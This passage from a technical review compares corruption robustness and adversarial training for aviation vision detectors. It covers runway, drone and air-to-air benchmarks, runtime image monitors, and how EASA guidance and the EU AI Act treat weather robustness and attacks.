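| Fog | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| Snow | 38.1 | 28.0 |
| **Average over 19 types** | **31.1** | **36.7** |

AP rose under 17 corruptions and fell only in fog and snow. Adversarially trained classifiers usually lose accuracy in fog too, but they also usually lose it at low contrast, where the detector gained 14 points. If classifiers lose accuracy in both conditions because they ignore faint edges, an adversarially trained detector should do worse in both as well.

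Kotyan and Vargas suggest that fog and snow differ most from the perturbations used in training and can hide small objects completely. Hidden objects would also hurt the ordinary detector, so only the difference from the training perturbations could explain why the new detector did worse. The contrastive loss may account for some of the gains, including the unusual one on clean images. The comparison has no detector trained with only one of the two additions, so it cannot separate their effects.

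### Seven corruptions for air-to-air detection

Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues (2024), in *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection*, built AOT-C, the first corruption benchmark for detecting other aircraft with onboard cameras. They applied seven simulated corruptions, each at four severities, to test images from the Airborne Object Tracking dataset. That dataset has 164 hours of flight video and comes from a 2021 competition run by Amazon Prime Air.

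Eight detectors were trained on clean images. All airborne objects counted as a single class, and a predicted box was correct if its intersection over union with the labelled box was at least 0.5. YOLOv5 was the most robust detector, and CenterNet2 had the second-best AP on clean images. The table compares them with the average of all eight.

| Test images | YOLOv5 | CenterNet2 | Average of eight detectors |
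|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.6 | 66.2 | 58.5 |
| Fog | 66.0 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| Rain | 64.2 | 55.2 | 53.9 |
| Far focus | 58.3 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Reduced colour depth | 49.8 | 35.6 | 34.2 |
| Near focus | 44.5 | 32.8 | 31.0 |
| Low light | 49.4 | 25.2 | 29.1 |
| Sensor noise | 32.5 | 10.8 | 13.8 |

Sensor noise did by far the most harm. It halved YOLOv5's AP and nearly disabled some of the other detectors. Fog and rain hardly affected YOLOv5, though CenterNet2 lost 12 AP points in fog.

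The paper gives YOLOv5's average over the seven corruptions as 51.4 in the text and 53.5 in the tables, but the seven scores in the detailed table average 52.1. YOLOv5 ranks first with any of these figures, since the next best detector is more than five points lower.

#### Why noise hides small targets

Suppose a target covers n pixels and differs in brightness from the sky by c, and the camera adds random noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging over the target reduces the noise to σ/√n, so the target stands out from the noise by a factor of:

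$$\frac{c\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

If c and σ are both 0.1, a target of 30 × 30 pixels stands out from the noise by a factor of 30, but one of 3 × 3 pixels stands out by a factor of only 3. At a factor of 3, random noise elsewhere in a large frame can look as strong as the target. Many targets in air-to-air images are small, which probably explains why noise was so harmful.

Noise is also the degradation that adversarial training most clearly helps classifiers handle, so this training might help an air-traffic detector more than a runway detector. Its likely effect in the low-light test is unclear because that test combines noise with darkening.

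#### Why the fog result is limited

Arsenos and colleagues designed the corruptions to keep the target visible at every severity. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since a detector can't find an aircraft that isn't visible, but it leaves out the fog that matters most. Under the visibility formula used earlier for the runway edge, a drone 1 kilometre away keeps 14% of its contrast when visibility is 2 kilometres, but only 2% when it is 1 kilometre. A test that keeps the drone visible includes fog with 2-kilometre visibility but probably not fog with 1-kilometre visibility.

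YOLOv5's score of 66.0 in fog therefore shows only that light fog does little harm to air-to-air detection when the target is still visible.

### Real drone flights

Arsenos and colleagues also recorded 10,641 images on real flights, from a commercial DJI Mavic drone and a custom drone with a GoPro camera. Conditions included cloud, light rain and strong sunlight, and the other aircraft suddenly changed speed, direction and altitude. The researchers tested each detector before and after fine-tuning it on images with the simulated corruptions.

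| Detector | Clean test images, before | Clean test images, after | Real flights, before | Real flights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 37.3 | 48.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 56.4 | 56.1 | 24.8 | 30.4 |
| YOLOX | 69.3 | 66.4 | 32.7 | 37.9 |
| RetinaNet | 35.7 | 36.1 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 52.9 | 51.2 | 29.0 | 32.9 |
| DiffusionDet | 63.8 | 62.4 | 28.5 | 29.3 |
| DETR | 58.7 | 58.1 | 33.4 | 39.1 |
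| CenterNet2 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 38.9 | 42.3 |

Fine-tuning raised AP on the real flights for every detector, by 4.8 points on average and by 11.3 for YOLOv5. AP on clean images fell by less than one point on average. These gains are the most direct evidence that fine-tuning on simulated degradation can improve an aviation detector on real images.

It is less clear why adversarial training helped. The flights differed from the training data in cameras, surroundings and target movement as well as weather, and the results do not separate these conditions. The comparison also lacks detectors given the same amount of extra training on clean images, so some of the gain might come from longer training.

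Scores on the AOT-C benchmark only roughly predicted performance on the real flights. Arsenos and colleagues conclude that robustness to corruptions is closely related to performance on new data, with CenterNet2 a notable exception. But across the eight detectors before fine-tuning, AP on the real flights had a correlation of 0.59 with average AP on the corruptions and 0.87 with AP on clean images. Eight detectors are too few for a firm conclusion, and RetinaNet's low scores raise both correlations. AOT-C was more useful than clean images for picking a single detector. Its top scorer, YOLOv5, came second on the real flights before fine-tuning and first afterwards, whereas YOLOX, the top scorer on clean images, came fourth both times.

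### Training on simulated weather

Other studies of drone detection also found that training on degraded images helps. *Impact of Adverse Weather and Image Distortions on Vision-Based UAV Detection* (2024) tested five popular detectors on images of drones against complex backgrounds. Torrential rain, strong noise and strong motion blur lowered the best detector's score. Adding weather effects to the training images raised YOLOv5's scores in severe rain, noise and motion blur.

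*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) measured the gain from training on foggy images at different fog levels, using average precision (AP) averaged over increasingly strict requirements for box position. A detector trained on both clear and foggy images beat the ordinary one at every fog level. The largest gain was 32 points, in moderate fog. In heavy fog, AP rose only from 2.2 to 9.3, because training cannot recover a drone that has almost vanished from the image. In clear sky, the fog-trained detector scored 9.1% lower than the ordinary one.

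That study simulated fog with a fixed brightness (A in the fog equation), so the detector might have learned to handle only that shade. The researchers therefore repeated the test at three values of A, and the fog-trained detector did better at all three.

Another option is to remove the fog from the image before detection. According to *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), this helps most when the detector has never trained on fog. As the share of foggy training images increased, the detector's scores on foggy and restored images approached its score on clear ones, and restoration helped less. Restoration can also alter edges and fine textures so that they match neither the clear nor the foggy training images.

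*Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (2024) used text prompts to generate bad-weather versions of clear landing scenes, then trained a network on the pairs to restore the clear view before the image goes to a runway detector. The drone results suggest that the detector should be trained on the bad-weather versions too.

Designers can also change the object instead of the network. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) reversed the mathematics of adversarial attacks to find a landing pad pattern that a network could locate as easily as possible. In a simulator with heavy weather effects, a drone landed more reliably on this pad than on a standard one. Runway markings follow international standards, so airports can't freely repaint them, but the method might suit private drone pads.

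Training on simulated weather is the obvious alternative to adversarial training for an aircraft developer, and the evidence that it helps in fog is much stronger. None of these studies measured resistance to attacks, so they cannot show whether one detector could be robust to both weather and attacks.

### Worst-case scenes for a taxiing aircraft

The work closest to adversarial training for bad visibility on a runway concerns taxiing. In *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, Agarwal and Chinchali (2022) used images from a wing-mounted camera in the flight simulator X-Plane. Their network estimates the aircraft's distance and heading relative to the runway centreline, rather than drawing bounding boxes, and a controller uses the estimate to steer.

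The adversary changes a compact description v of the scene instead of individual pixels. A second network, called a decoder, turns the description back into an image. The adversary looks for a new description v̄ that minimizes:

$$-J(\bar v) + \kappa\,\lVert v-\bar v\rVert^2$$

J is a penalty on the resulting steering that grows with deviations from the centreline and with control effort. The other term keeps the new scene close to the original, with a strength set by κ. The researchers generated difficult scenes this way, added them to the training set and retrained the network. Many of the new scenes had a blurred centreline, as if in fog.

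The network was trained only on bright morning and afternoon images. On night images, its errors in predicting the path were 89% smaller than those of a network trained with random changes to contrast, brightness and blur, and its steering cost was 36% lower. On ordinary daytime images, it did slightly worse than the other network.

The night result has an important weakness because the decoder had trained on night images so that it could draw them, even though the steering network had not. Some knowledge of night could therefore have reached the steering network through the generated scenes, and a plot of the scene descriptions shows many of them close to real night scenes. The comparison also did not include a network trained against small pixel changes.

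Like Robey and colleagues' worst-weather training for traffic signs, this experiment supports searching for difficult conditions during training rather than difficult pixel changes. It shows that adversarial training can help at night when the adversary controls those conditions, but it does not measure the effect of adversarial training with pixel changes limited to 8/255.

### Runway detectors

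The images in LARD 2.0 show clear weather, so they provide no direct evidence about fog or darkness, though Bougacha and colleagues plan to add clouds, night scenes and seasonal changes. Only two of the five image sources, the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator, can control weather. The other three show satellite images laid over a terrain model.

In tests on clear images, a detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from every other source. Training on all five sources gave the best average performance. In future weather tests, a detector trained on bad weather from X-Plane alone might learn the look of X-Plane's graphics along with the look of fog. Also adding simulated fog to the satellite-based images would reduce that risk.

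Bougacha and colleagues also tested training slightly beyond the intended operating limits. They trained one detector only on runways within the specified approach angles and distances, and a second also on runways just outside them. Of 8,178 test runways just outside the limits, the first detected 57% and the second 95%. These limits are geometric, but the same approach could apply to visibility. A system intended for visibility above 5 kilometres might do better near that limit if its training images included visibility down to 3 kilometres.

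#### Five corruptions on 2,212 runway images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how image degradation affects a runway detector. They trained a very small version of YOLOv5 on 6,410 clear synthetic images of 22 runways from the original LARD dataset. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with five corruptions at three severities.

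Their standard was strict. A box needed an intersection over union of at least 0.7, and one missed runway or false box made the whole image count as an error. On the uncorrupted images, the detector was wrong 20.2% of the time, partly because some of those images lay outside the approach limits used in training. The error rates on corrupted images, in per cent, were:

| Degradation | Mild | Medium | Strong |
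|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2 | 26.1 | 29.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27.2 | 38.6 | 40.7 |
| Brightness | 28.1 | 45.1 | 60.5 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 42.1 | 61.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 31.9 | 60.0 | 81.6 |

Noise harmed detection the most and fog the least, as in AOT-C. Two independent aviation tests therefore suggest that ordinary detectors are weakest against noise, the type of degradation that adversarial training helps classifiers with most.

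The fog result also needs caution, because the fog in the standard corruptions is a random cloudy texture laid over the picture and does not get thicker with distance. The test images show runways from up to 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 kilometres) away. In real fog with a visibility of 1 kilometre, a runway even 3 kilometres away would keep less than a thousandth of a per cent of its contrast, and no camera could detect it. The detector's 71% success rate in "strong" fog therefore comes from images in which the runway is still visible.

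Brightness did much more harm here than to the CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose accuracy barely changed. One likely reason is that a runway's white markings and pale concrete already have pixel values near the maximum. Brightening the image would push both to the maximum and erase the contrast between them, as glare does.

#### What the monitors caught

Dario and colleagues also tested three monitors that reject images when the detector may be unreliable. A position monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the approach limits. An image monitor compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edge detail and entropy (a measure of how varied its pixel values are) with the ranges in the training images. A feature monitor compares the detector's internal values with those from cases where its detections were correct.

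On the uncorrupted images, using all three monitors reduced the share of images with an uncaught error from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the monitors rejected a correct answer in another 31.1% of images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this loss of availability is still too high for a safety-critical system.

The image monitor caught most errors on corrupted images by rejecting almost every image. Under strong noise, brightness and defocus blur, it rejected all of them. In strong fog, uncaught errors fell from 29.3% to 1.2% of images, but the monitor also discarded 94% of the detector's correct answers. But under medium frosted-glass blur, uncaught errors fell only from 38.6% to 32.7%. The feature monitor rejected fewer correct answers but missed most errors. Under strong noise, it caught less than 6% of them.

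The image monitor checks only the image, so it would reject a noisy one even if adversarial training had enabled the detector to handle it. In mild noise, the monitor rejected 99.8% of images, including the two thirds that the ordinary detector got right. A developer who made the detector more robust would also have to widen the monitor's limits for the aircraft to benefit.

### The federated runway study

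*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* trained a runway network on adversarial images but did not test its robustness to weather. The method uses federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without exchanging their images. Each of five simulated organizations had 2,800 images from the original LARD dataset and made an adversarial copy of each one. As in AdvProp, clean and adversarial images went through separate normalization layers.

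The tests used 2,221 synthetic images and 103 images from real landing footage, both unaltered and under seven kinds of attack. The score is the average error in six quantities, such as the distance to the runway and the aircraft's pitch, so it is not comparable with AP. Under attack, the error rose from 19.5% to 21.4% on synthetic images and from 26.3% to 29.0% on real ones.

Without adversarial training, the error on attacked synthetic images was 43.9%, so the method clearly helped against these attacks. The test was fairly easy, though, because the same algorithms produced the attacks for training and testing. The study also does not report the network's accuracy on clean images without adversarial training, so it is unclear whether the added robustness reduced accuracy in clear air or in fog.

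Researchers studying attacks have mostly avoided weather too. Chen and Chu review systems that look down at the ground from aircraft and satellites, and they note that studies of digital attacks on optical sensors disregard the complex weather in which such systems operate. Researchers who test printed patterns on or near real objects work in real weather but can't control it. In one such test that Chen and Chu describe, the patterns lowered the detection scores of vehicles by 25% to 85%, depending on the vehicle and the conditions.

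### The missing experiment

Researchers could fill the gap with existing tools. LARD 2.0 stores each scene as a file with the aircraft's position, attitude, date and time. Researchers could render the same scenes in X-Plane and Flight Simulator in clear air, at visibilities of 10, 5, 2 and 1 kilometres, in rain, at dusk and at night. Each set of images would then differ only in weather and lighting, and the simulated fog would obscure distant objects more than near ones. They could then add sensor noise and compression in the order they occur on an aircraft.

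The team would train copies of one detector in several ways:

- ordinary training on clear images
- training with Gaussian noise
- training on simulated weather
- adversarial training at radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with attacks on both the labels and the box positions
- adversarial training combined with simulated weather

Testing the combined method matters most for a developer, because it would show whether weather training can prevent the loss of accuracy in fog that adversarial training causes in classifiers. Training at several radii is also necessary, because the best radius for corrupted images on CIFAR-10 was far below the usual benchmark radius. Each method would need several training runs so that chance differences between runs are not mistaken for effects of the method.

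Besides AP, the team should report missed runways, false boxes and position errors separately for each condition, along with the distance at which the detector first finds the runway and keeps finding it. That distance would also test the faint-edge explanation directly. If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint edges, the distance should shrink in fog as the radius grows and change much less in clear air.

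The number of runways matters more than the number of images, because a detector that misses a runway in one image is likely to miss it in others. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of runways and their errors are unrelated. On 2,212 independent images, the measured difference between them would usually be below about 2.4 percentage points. If those images instead showed 79 runways, 28 times each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between images of the same runway, that margin would grow to about 4.6 points, enough to hide a real effect. LARD 2.0 has about 980 runways, which would reduce this problem.

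The team should also test the same detectors against strong multi-step attacks in clear and foggy scenes, because a developer who needs protection from attackers would benefit little from better performance in fog if that protection were lost. The tests should include real approach footage sorted by visibility and time of day. For air traffic, the team could test adversarially trained detectors on AOT-C, and on the drone recordings of Arsenos and colleagues if someone first labelled those recordings by weather.

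Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours on standard hardware to generate the images from each source, and a few minutes to label them automatically. At that rate, generating images for eight conditions in two simulators would take less than a month on one computer. Adversarial training with a seven-step attack on each image would take about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and attacking labels and boxes separately would nearly double that. With a detector as small as the one Dario and colleagues used, a university laboratory could probably still manage it.

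## What aviation rules ask about attacks and about adverse conditions

The experiment outlined above would give a developer separate scores for weather and for attacks, and a certification authority might want both. European Union law sets separate requirements for the two, covering natural disturbances under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also handles attacks as a security matter, but its guidance puts adversarial tests under the same objective as tests in fog and snow. The United States decides case by case.

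### How EASA defines robustness and stability

EASA's main guidance is Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, published in March 2024. It covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and one of its use cases is Daedalean's camera-based landing guidance system. The paper is not binding. EASA wrote it to show applicants what to expect and can refer to it in certification projects until formal rules exist.

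EASA defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance under all foreseeable conditions. For the machine-learning part of a system, it divides this into generalisation (performance on new data) and robustness in adverse conditions. Adverse conditions include rare situations within the intended operating limits, inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial cases. EASA's term "robustness" therefore covers both corruption and adversarial robustness.

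Stability is a separate property. A model f is stable if small changes to an input x cause only small changes in the output:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert<\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert<\varepsilon$$

Here δ is the perturbation radius, and ε limits the change in the output instead of the input. EASA gives no value for either limit and does not choose a norm. The formula also does not require the output to be correct, so a detector that always marks the wrong strip of ground could satisfy it.

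Taken literally, the formula requires adversarial robustness, because it applies to every altered input within δ, including the worst one. But EASA gives sensor noise as its example of a disturbance, and the tests it suggests as evidence measure corruption robustness, because they use the fluctuations a developer expects in operation.

The difference is large for a camera. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, typically moves a 1024 × 576 colour image by an ℓ2 distance of 13.3, so δ would have to be at least that large to cover it. A runway 6 kilometres away covers about 7 by 16 pixels in such an image. If it differs from the grass by 0.3 in each colour channel, repainting it as grass moves the image by only 0.3 × √(7 × 16 × 3), or about 5.5. A δ that covers ordinary noise would therefore also cover an image with no runway, and a working detector must change its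 output for that image.

The ℓ∞ norm avoids this contradiction but sets a very hard target. The largest noise value among the frame's 1.8 million values would be about 13 grey levels, while the usual benchmark radius is 8. A developer can realistically meet the stability objective only by testing typical noise, and those tests provide little information about attacks.

### The objectives and their evidence

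EASA asks the developer to test the network twice, once as the trained model (the network after training) and once as the inference model (the version engineers have converted to run on the aircraft's computer). Separate objectives cover information security.

| Objective | What the developer should verify or document | Evidence EASA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Tests with expected input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, in normal and rare situations |
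| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Tests in rare situations such as snow and fog, tests on inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial tests |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model | The same kinds of test as for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions | Tests in rare situations such as snow and fog, and on inputs unlike the training data |
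| IS-01 | Information security risks that affect safety | An assessment that considers attacks on the model's inputs and its training data, and attempts to learn how it works |
| IS-02 | An approach to reducing those risks | Security controls specific to machine learning, added to the usual ones |
| IS-03 | Whether the controls work | Tests against the specific threat, including the adversarial tests under LM-13 |

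None of these objectives sets a pass mark, so the developer derives one from the safety assessment, which translates the model's error rates into the probability of a failure. EASA also asks the developer to study conditions in which errors are unusually frequent, and to reduce the risk through the system's architecture or operating limits. If adversarial training made a runway detector worse in fog, this analysis should show it, provided the test set has enough foggy images.

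LM-13 describes adversarial tests broadly, as cases that do not come from the system's requirements but may affect its expected behaviour. EASA suggests finding them with optimisation tools that imitate an attacker. The developer could then add the damaging inputs to the data and retrain the model to make it more robust.

Retraining on a fixed set of adversarial images is a simple form of adversarial training. It is probably weaker than the method of Mądry and colleagues, which generates new attacks throughout training, because a fixed set reflects only the old model's weaknesses. It could still cause some of the accuracy losses in fog and at low contrast that researchers have measured in adversarially trained classifiers. A developer who retrains a detector to do better on the adversarial tests in LM-13 should therefore repeat the fog and snow tests in the same objective.

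The suggested evidence for the inference model leaves out adversarial tests, although EASA's definition of adverse conditions includes them. Converting the trained model into the inference model can change its behaviour, for example by storing its weights with less precision. Under another objective, IMP-06, the developer should verify that conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties. IMP-06 would cover resistance to attacks only if the developer had listed it as one of those properties.

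### Attacks as an information security risk

EASA's security objectives build on existing rules for "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. Under those rules, a developer identifies threats, reduces the risks to an acceptable level and checks that the protections work. EASA has an additional scale for deciding how much of the security guidance applies to a given system.

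IS-01 names evasion, in which an attacker makes small changes to a model's inputs to cause large changes in its outputs. Norm-bounded adversarial training addresses this threat. In poisoning, an attacker alters the training data. In an "oracle" attack, the attacker sends the model chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare for evasion. Adversarial training on the model's inputs is not designed to stop poisoning or oracle attacks.

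An attacker could also paint a misleading pattern near a runway without touching any electronics. The older rules may not fit that case well, but EASA's description of evasion is broad enough to include it. However, such a large, visible change would exceed the small perturbations in EASA's wording and the limits used in most adversarial training.

EASA acknowledges that researchers have found no protection that works in all cases, and that a machine-learning system's defences may weaken faster than those of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore asks designers to make systems fail safely under attacks nobody foresaw. For a landing system, designers could compare the camera's position estimate with an independent one. This check could catch an error whether fog or an attacker caused it.

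### What the operational design domain does

EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which describes the conditions in which the whole system is meant to work, from the operational design domain (ODD), which does the same for the system's machine-learning part. Both can include limits on weather, geography and time of day. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes these definitions as central to learning assurance, EASA's counterpart to the development process for conventional software.

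The ODD determines what a fog test has to show. If a runway detector's ODD extends down to a visibility of 2 kilometres, an approach at 2.5 kilometres is a rare case within the limits, and the detector has to perform well enough to meet its safety targets. If the ODD stops at 5 kilometres, the same approach is outside it. EASA still expects tests on such inputs, but the sensible aim is for the system to detect that the image is outside its ODD and reject it.

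A developer could therefore address the drop in fog performance from adversarial training by narrowing the ODD, but the system would then be available on fewer days, and the weather could still change during an approach. Narrowing the ODD does not protect against attacks, because an attacker can act in any weather.

To complete the verification under LM-16, EASA also requires the developer to evaluate performance over all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose the parameters are visibility, time of day, rain, sun position and distance, each divided into four ranges. There are 10 pairs of parameters with 16 combinations each, so the developer needs results for 160 combinations, such as low visibility at night. This is far fewer than the 1,024 combinations of all five parameters, but the results would still be much more informative than a single average.

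Choosing the parameters is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives limited guidance on defining the two domains and tracing one to the other. For example, an airline's operating limit might be a runway visual range in metres, while the network's performance may depend on image contrast, which can differ between day and night at the same visibility.

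After approval, EASA expects the developer to record data that show whether the assumptions behind the ODD still hold. These records could reveal a distribution shift, such as haze that is more common on a new route than in the test images.

### What MLEAP found about robustness methods

EASA managed a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to find practical ways to meet EASA's objectives. According to EASA (2024), Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year project, and its findings will support EASA's rulemaking. The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), gives the contractors' views and does not commit EASA.

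Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues note in the project's summary, *MLEAP*, that EASA uses "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while the international ISO/IEC standards tend to call both robustness. A supplier's claim of "robustness" under an ISO/IEC standard may therefore rest on different evidence from what EASA wants.

The project compared three groups of methods:

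- **Statistical methods** measure performance on test data. They suit stability and are probably the easiest to set up, but they need a lot of data.
- **Formal methods** prove that a property holds. They suit stability and questions about which states a system can reach, but the more scalable ones give less precise answers.
- **Empirical methods**, such as field trials, rely partly on expert judgment. They are moderately suitable for every property the project considered.

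Galibert and colleagues conclude that most stability and robustness properties can be verified only locally, around particular inputs, except for some models with few inputs. A certificate for one runway image therefore cannot meet LM-12, which covers the whole operational design domain. A developer can use such certificates as supporting evidence, but needs statistical tests to cover the rest of the domain.

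The project also distinguished between image changes at the pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario levels. Norm-bounded attacks change pixels. Fog is better described as a change of domain, and a parked vehicle that hides part of a runway is a change to the scene. A test plan that lists these levels separately would make it harder to present good results against pixel changes as evidence of robustness to weather.

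The project tried to calculate generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, the kind that an aircraft's camera system would use. None of the methods for checking whether a dataset is complete could isolate a single cause of incompleteness, so experts still have to interpret the results.

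Galibert and colleagues also question what 95% accuracy means if nobody examines the 5% of cases that are wrong. For a landing system, errors spread evenly over all approaches would be quite different from errors concentrated in fog.

MLEAP's three test cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of parked aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. None involved a forward-facing camera in bad weather, so although MLEAP compares the available tools, it does not show whether adversarial training helps or harms a runway detector.

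### Robustness and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act separates attacks from adverse conditions more clearly than EASA does. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. To be robust, a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its environment. Backup systems are one way to achieve this.

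A separate paragraph on cybersecurity requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. It lists adversarial examples, along with data poisoning and other attacks. The draft European standard *prEN 18282*, on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI, also covers adversarial examples.

The cause of a disturbance therefore matters more than its appearance. Sun glare belongs under robustness, and a laser aimed at the camera probably belongs under cybersecurity, even if both saturate the same pixels. A damaged video frame fits the wording on errors and faults. Fog fits less well because it is neither an error nor a fault, but the Act's introduction also mentions unexpected situations when it explains robustness.

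The Act does not specify how to measure robustness or security, or what to do when they conflict. For robustness, a system has to be "as resilient as possible", and its security measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks. If adversarial training made a detector more resistant to attacks but raised its error rate in fog, the developer could defend the training as a security measure. A critic could object that the detector is no longer as resilient to its environment as it could be. Technical standards may eventually define how much robustness and security are enough.

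#### How the Act reaches aircraft

Article 15 does not apply directly to the aviation products that the Act leaves to sector-specific law. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. This requirement covers rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones.

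EASA responded with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA intends them to support AI in the areas covered by Article 108 and later to form a framework for other parts of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposal as general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. They apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will adapt the standards to individual aviation domains.

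EASA's more recent summary of its approach, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), largely separates robustness from attacks. It lists robustness testing under AI assurance, but covers cyber threats, along with data drift and misuse, in its questions about monitoring a system after deployment. An authority that followed this list would ask about both, but possibly at different stages and of different specialists. The people who approve a security measure might then never see how it affects test results in fog.

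The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends both the AI Act and the basic aviation regulation. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), it extends the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. The delay probably matters less to an aircraft developer than EASA's own timetable, because the requirements of Article 15 of the Act apply to aircraft through aviation rules.

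### The industry standard and the US position

EASA's objectives mostly cover what a developer has to show and leave open how to show it. A joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to give more detail on how. A working group of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, is writing it with a committee of SAE International, the engineering standards organisation. EASA plans to draw on the group's work to complete its own guidance on acceptable evidence.

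For camera systems, the most useful additions would be agreed methods for choosing noise levels, fog densities and attack strengths. Without them, two developers could both report completing the LM-13 tests, even if one used a perturbation radius of 1/255 and light mist while the other used 8/255 and dense fog.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which began formal work on AI assurance in about 2022, starts with individual applications. When a certification project raises a new technical question, the FAA can record it in an issue paper and agree with the applicant on how to resolve it. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance focuses on the evidence needed for specific uses, with broader standards to follow. In a 2022 report, the FAA also studied a neural network that finds runways to help guide small aircraft in landing.

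The FAA therefore has no general counterpart to LM-13 and does not ask every developer for both fog tests and adversarial tests. It has traditionally handled electronic attacks through special security conditions for individual aircraft designs, and in August 2024 it proposed making such conditions part of its general rules. As in Europe, the security review is separate from tests of ordinary performance. The US approach lets the FAA tailor the evidence it asks for to each system, but developers have less advance notice of which tests they will need.

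### What is in force and what is still proposed

No EU rule in force by December 2026 appears to set a specific test for the adversarial or corruption robustness of an aircraft's vision system. The table shows where each document stands and, for those still in progress, the date of the latest known step.

| Document | Status | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, including Articles 15 and 108 | In force since August 2024 | The Digital Omnibus extended the deadlines for high-risk systems in July 2026 |
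| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance, not binding | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed; adds advanced automation and other AI techniques | EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to them |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned | Still to come in September 2026 |
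| ED-324/ARP6983 | In preparation as of March 2024 | EASA described the work as under way in Issue 02 of its concept paper |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published plan, not a set of requirements | Published in 2024 |

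## Which robustness a safety assessment should put first

EASA's guidance calls for tests in adverse conditions and against attacks, but it does not settle what a developer should do when improving one result worsens the other. An assessor could prioritize weather and sensor faults, prioritize attacks, or require separate evidence for each.

### The case for weather and sensor faults

Every fleet encounters fog, rain and sensor noise, and a developer can estimate how often from weather records and maintenance logs. The developer can then multiply that frequency by the detector's error rate in those conditions to get an expected number of failures, as for any other aircraft part. No comparable records appear to exist for attacks on aircraft cameras.

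Ordinary conditions can also make a detector fail completely. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people. At a simulated dusk exposure with 4.5% of the original light, none of the three found anyone in either of two image collections. In a check on 300 real night images, only 2 of 759 people were found.

A pixel attack, by contrast, requires someone who can alter the camera's data and who chooses to keep the changes small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone studying an attack for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of it. An attacker with full control of an aircraft's image data could replace the whole picture, so it is not clear why they would limit their changes to 8 grey levels.

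Weather robustness is also easier to measure. A developer can estimate accuracy in fog by counting errors, whereas Ford and colleagues point out that computing adversarial robustness exactly means solving an NP-hard problem for every test image. They also argue that a network that makes errors on ordinary degraded images is already insecure, because an attacker can exploit those errors. If a landing system makes errors in fog, for example, an attacker could wait for foggy weather.

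A network that performs well in bad weather can still be vulnerable to attack. The CIFAR-10 networks designed for corrupted images had almost no resistance to attacks at the usual perturbation radius. An attacker might also prefer small changes because a crew or a monitor is less likely to detect them.

### The case for attacks

An attacker can choose the moment when a failure would do the most harm, such as the last seconds before landing. *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) argues that aviation's safety-oriented design deals with random failures and does not fundamentally address deliberate ones. In the study, 30 airline pilots faced simulated attacks on existing warning and landing systems, and in 38% of cases they switched the attacked safety system off. Crews could likewise switch off a camera system that is under attack and be without it for the rest of the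 flight.

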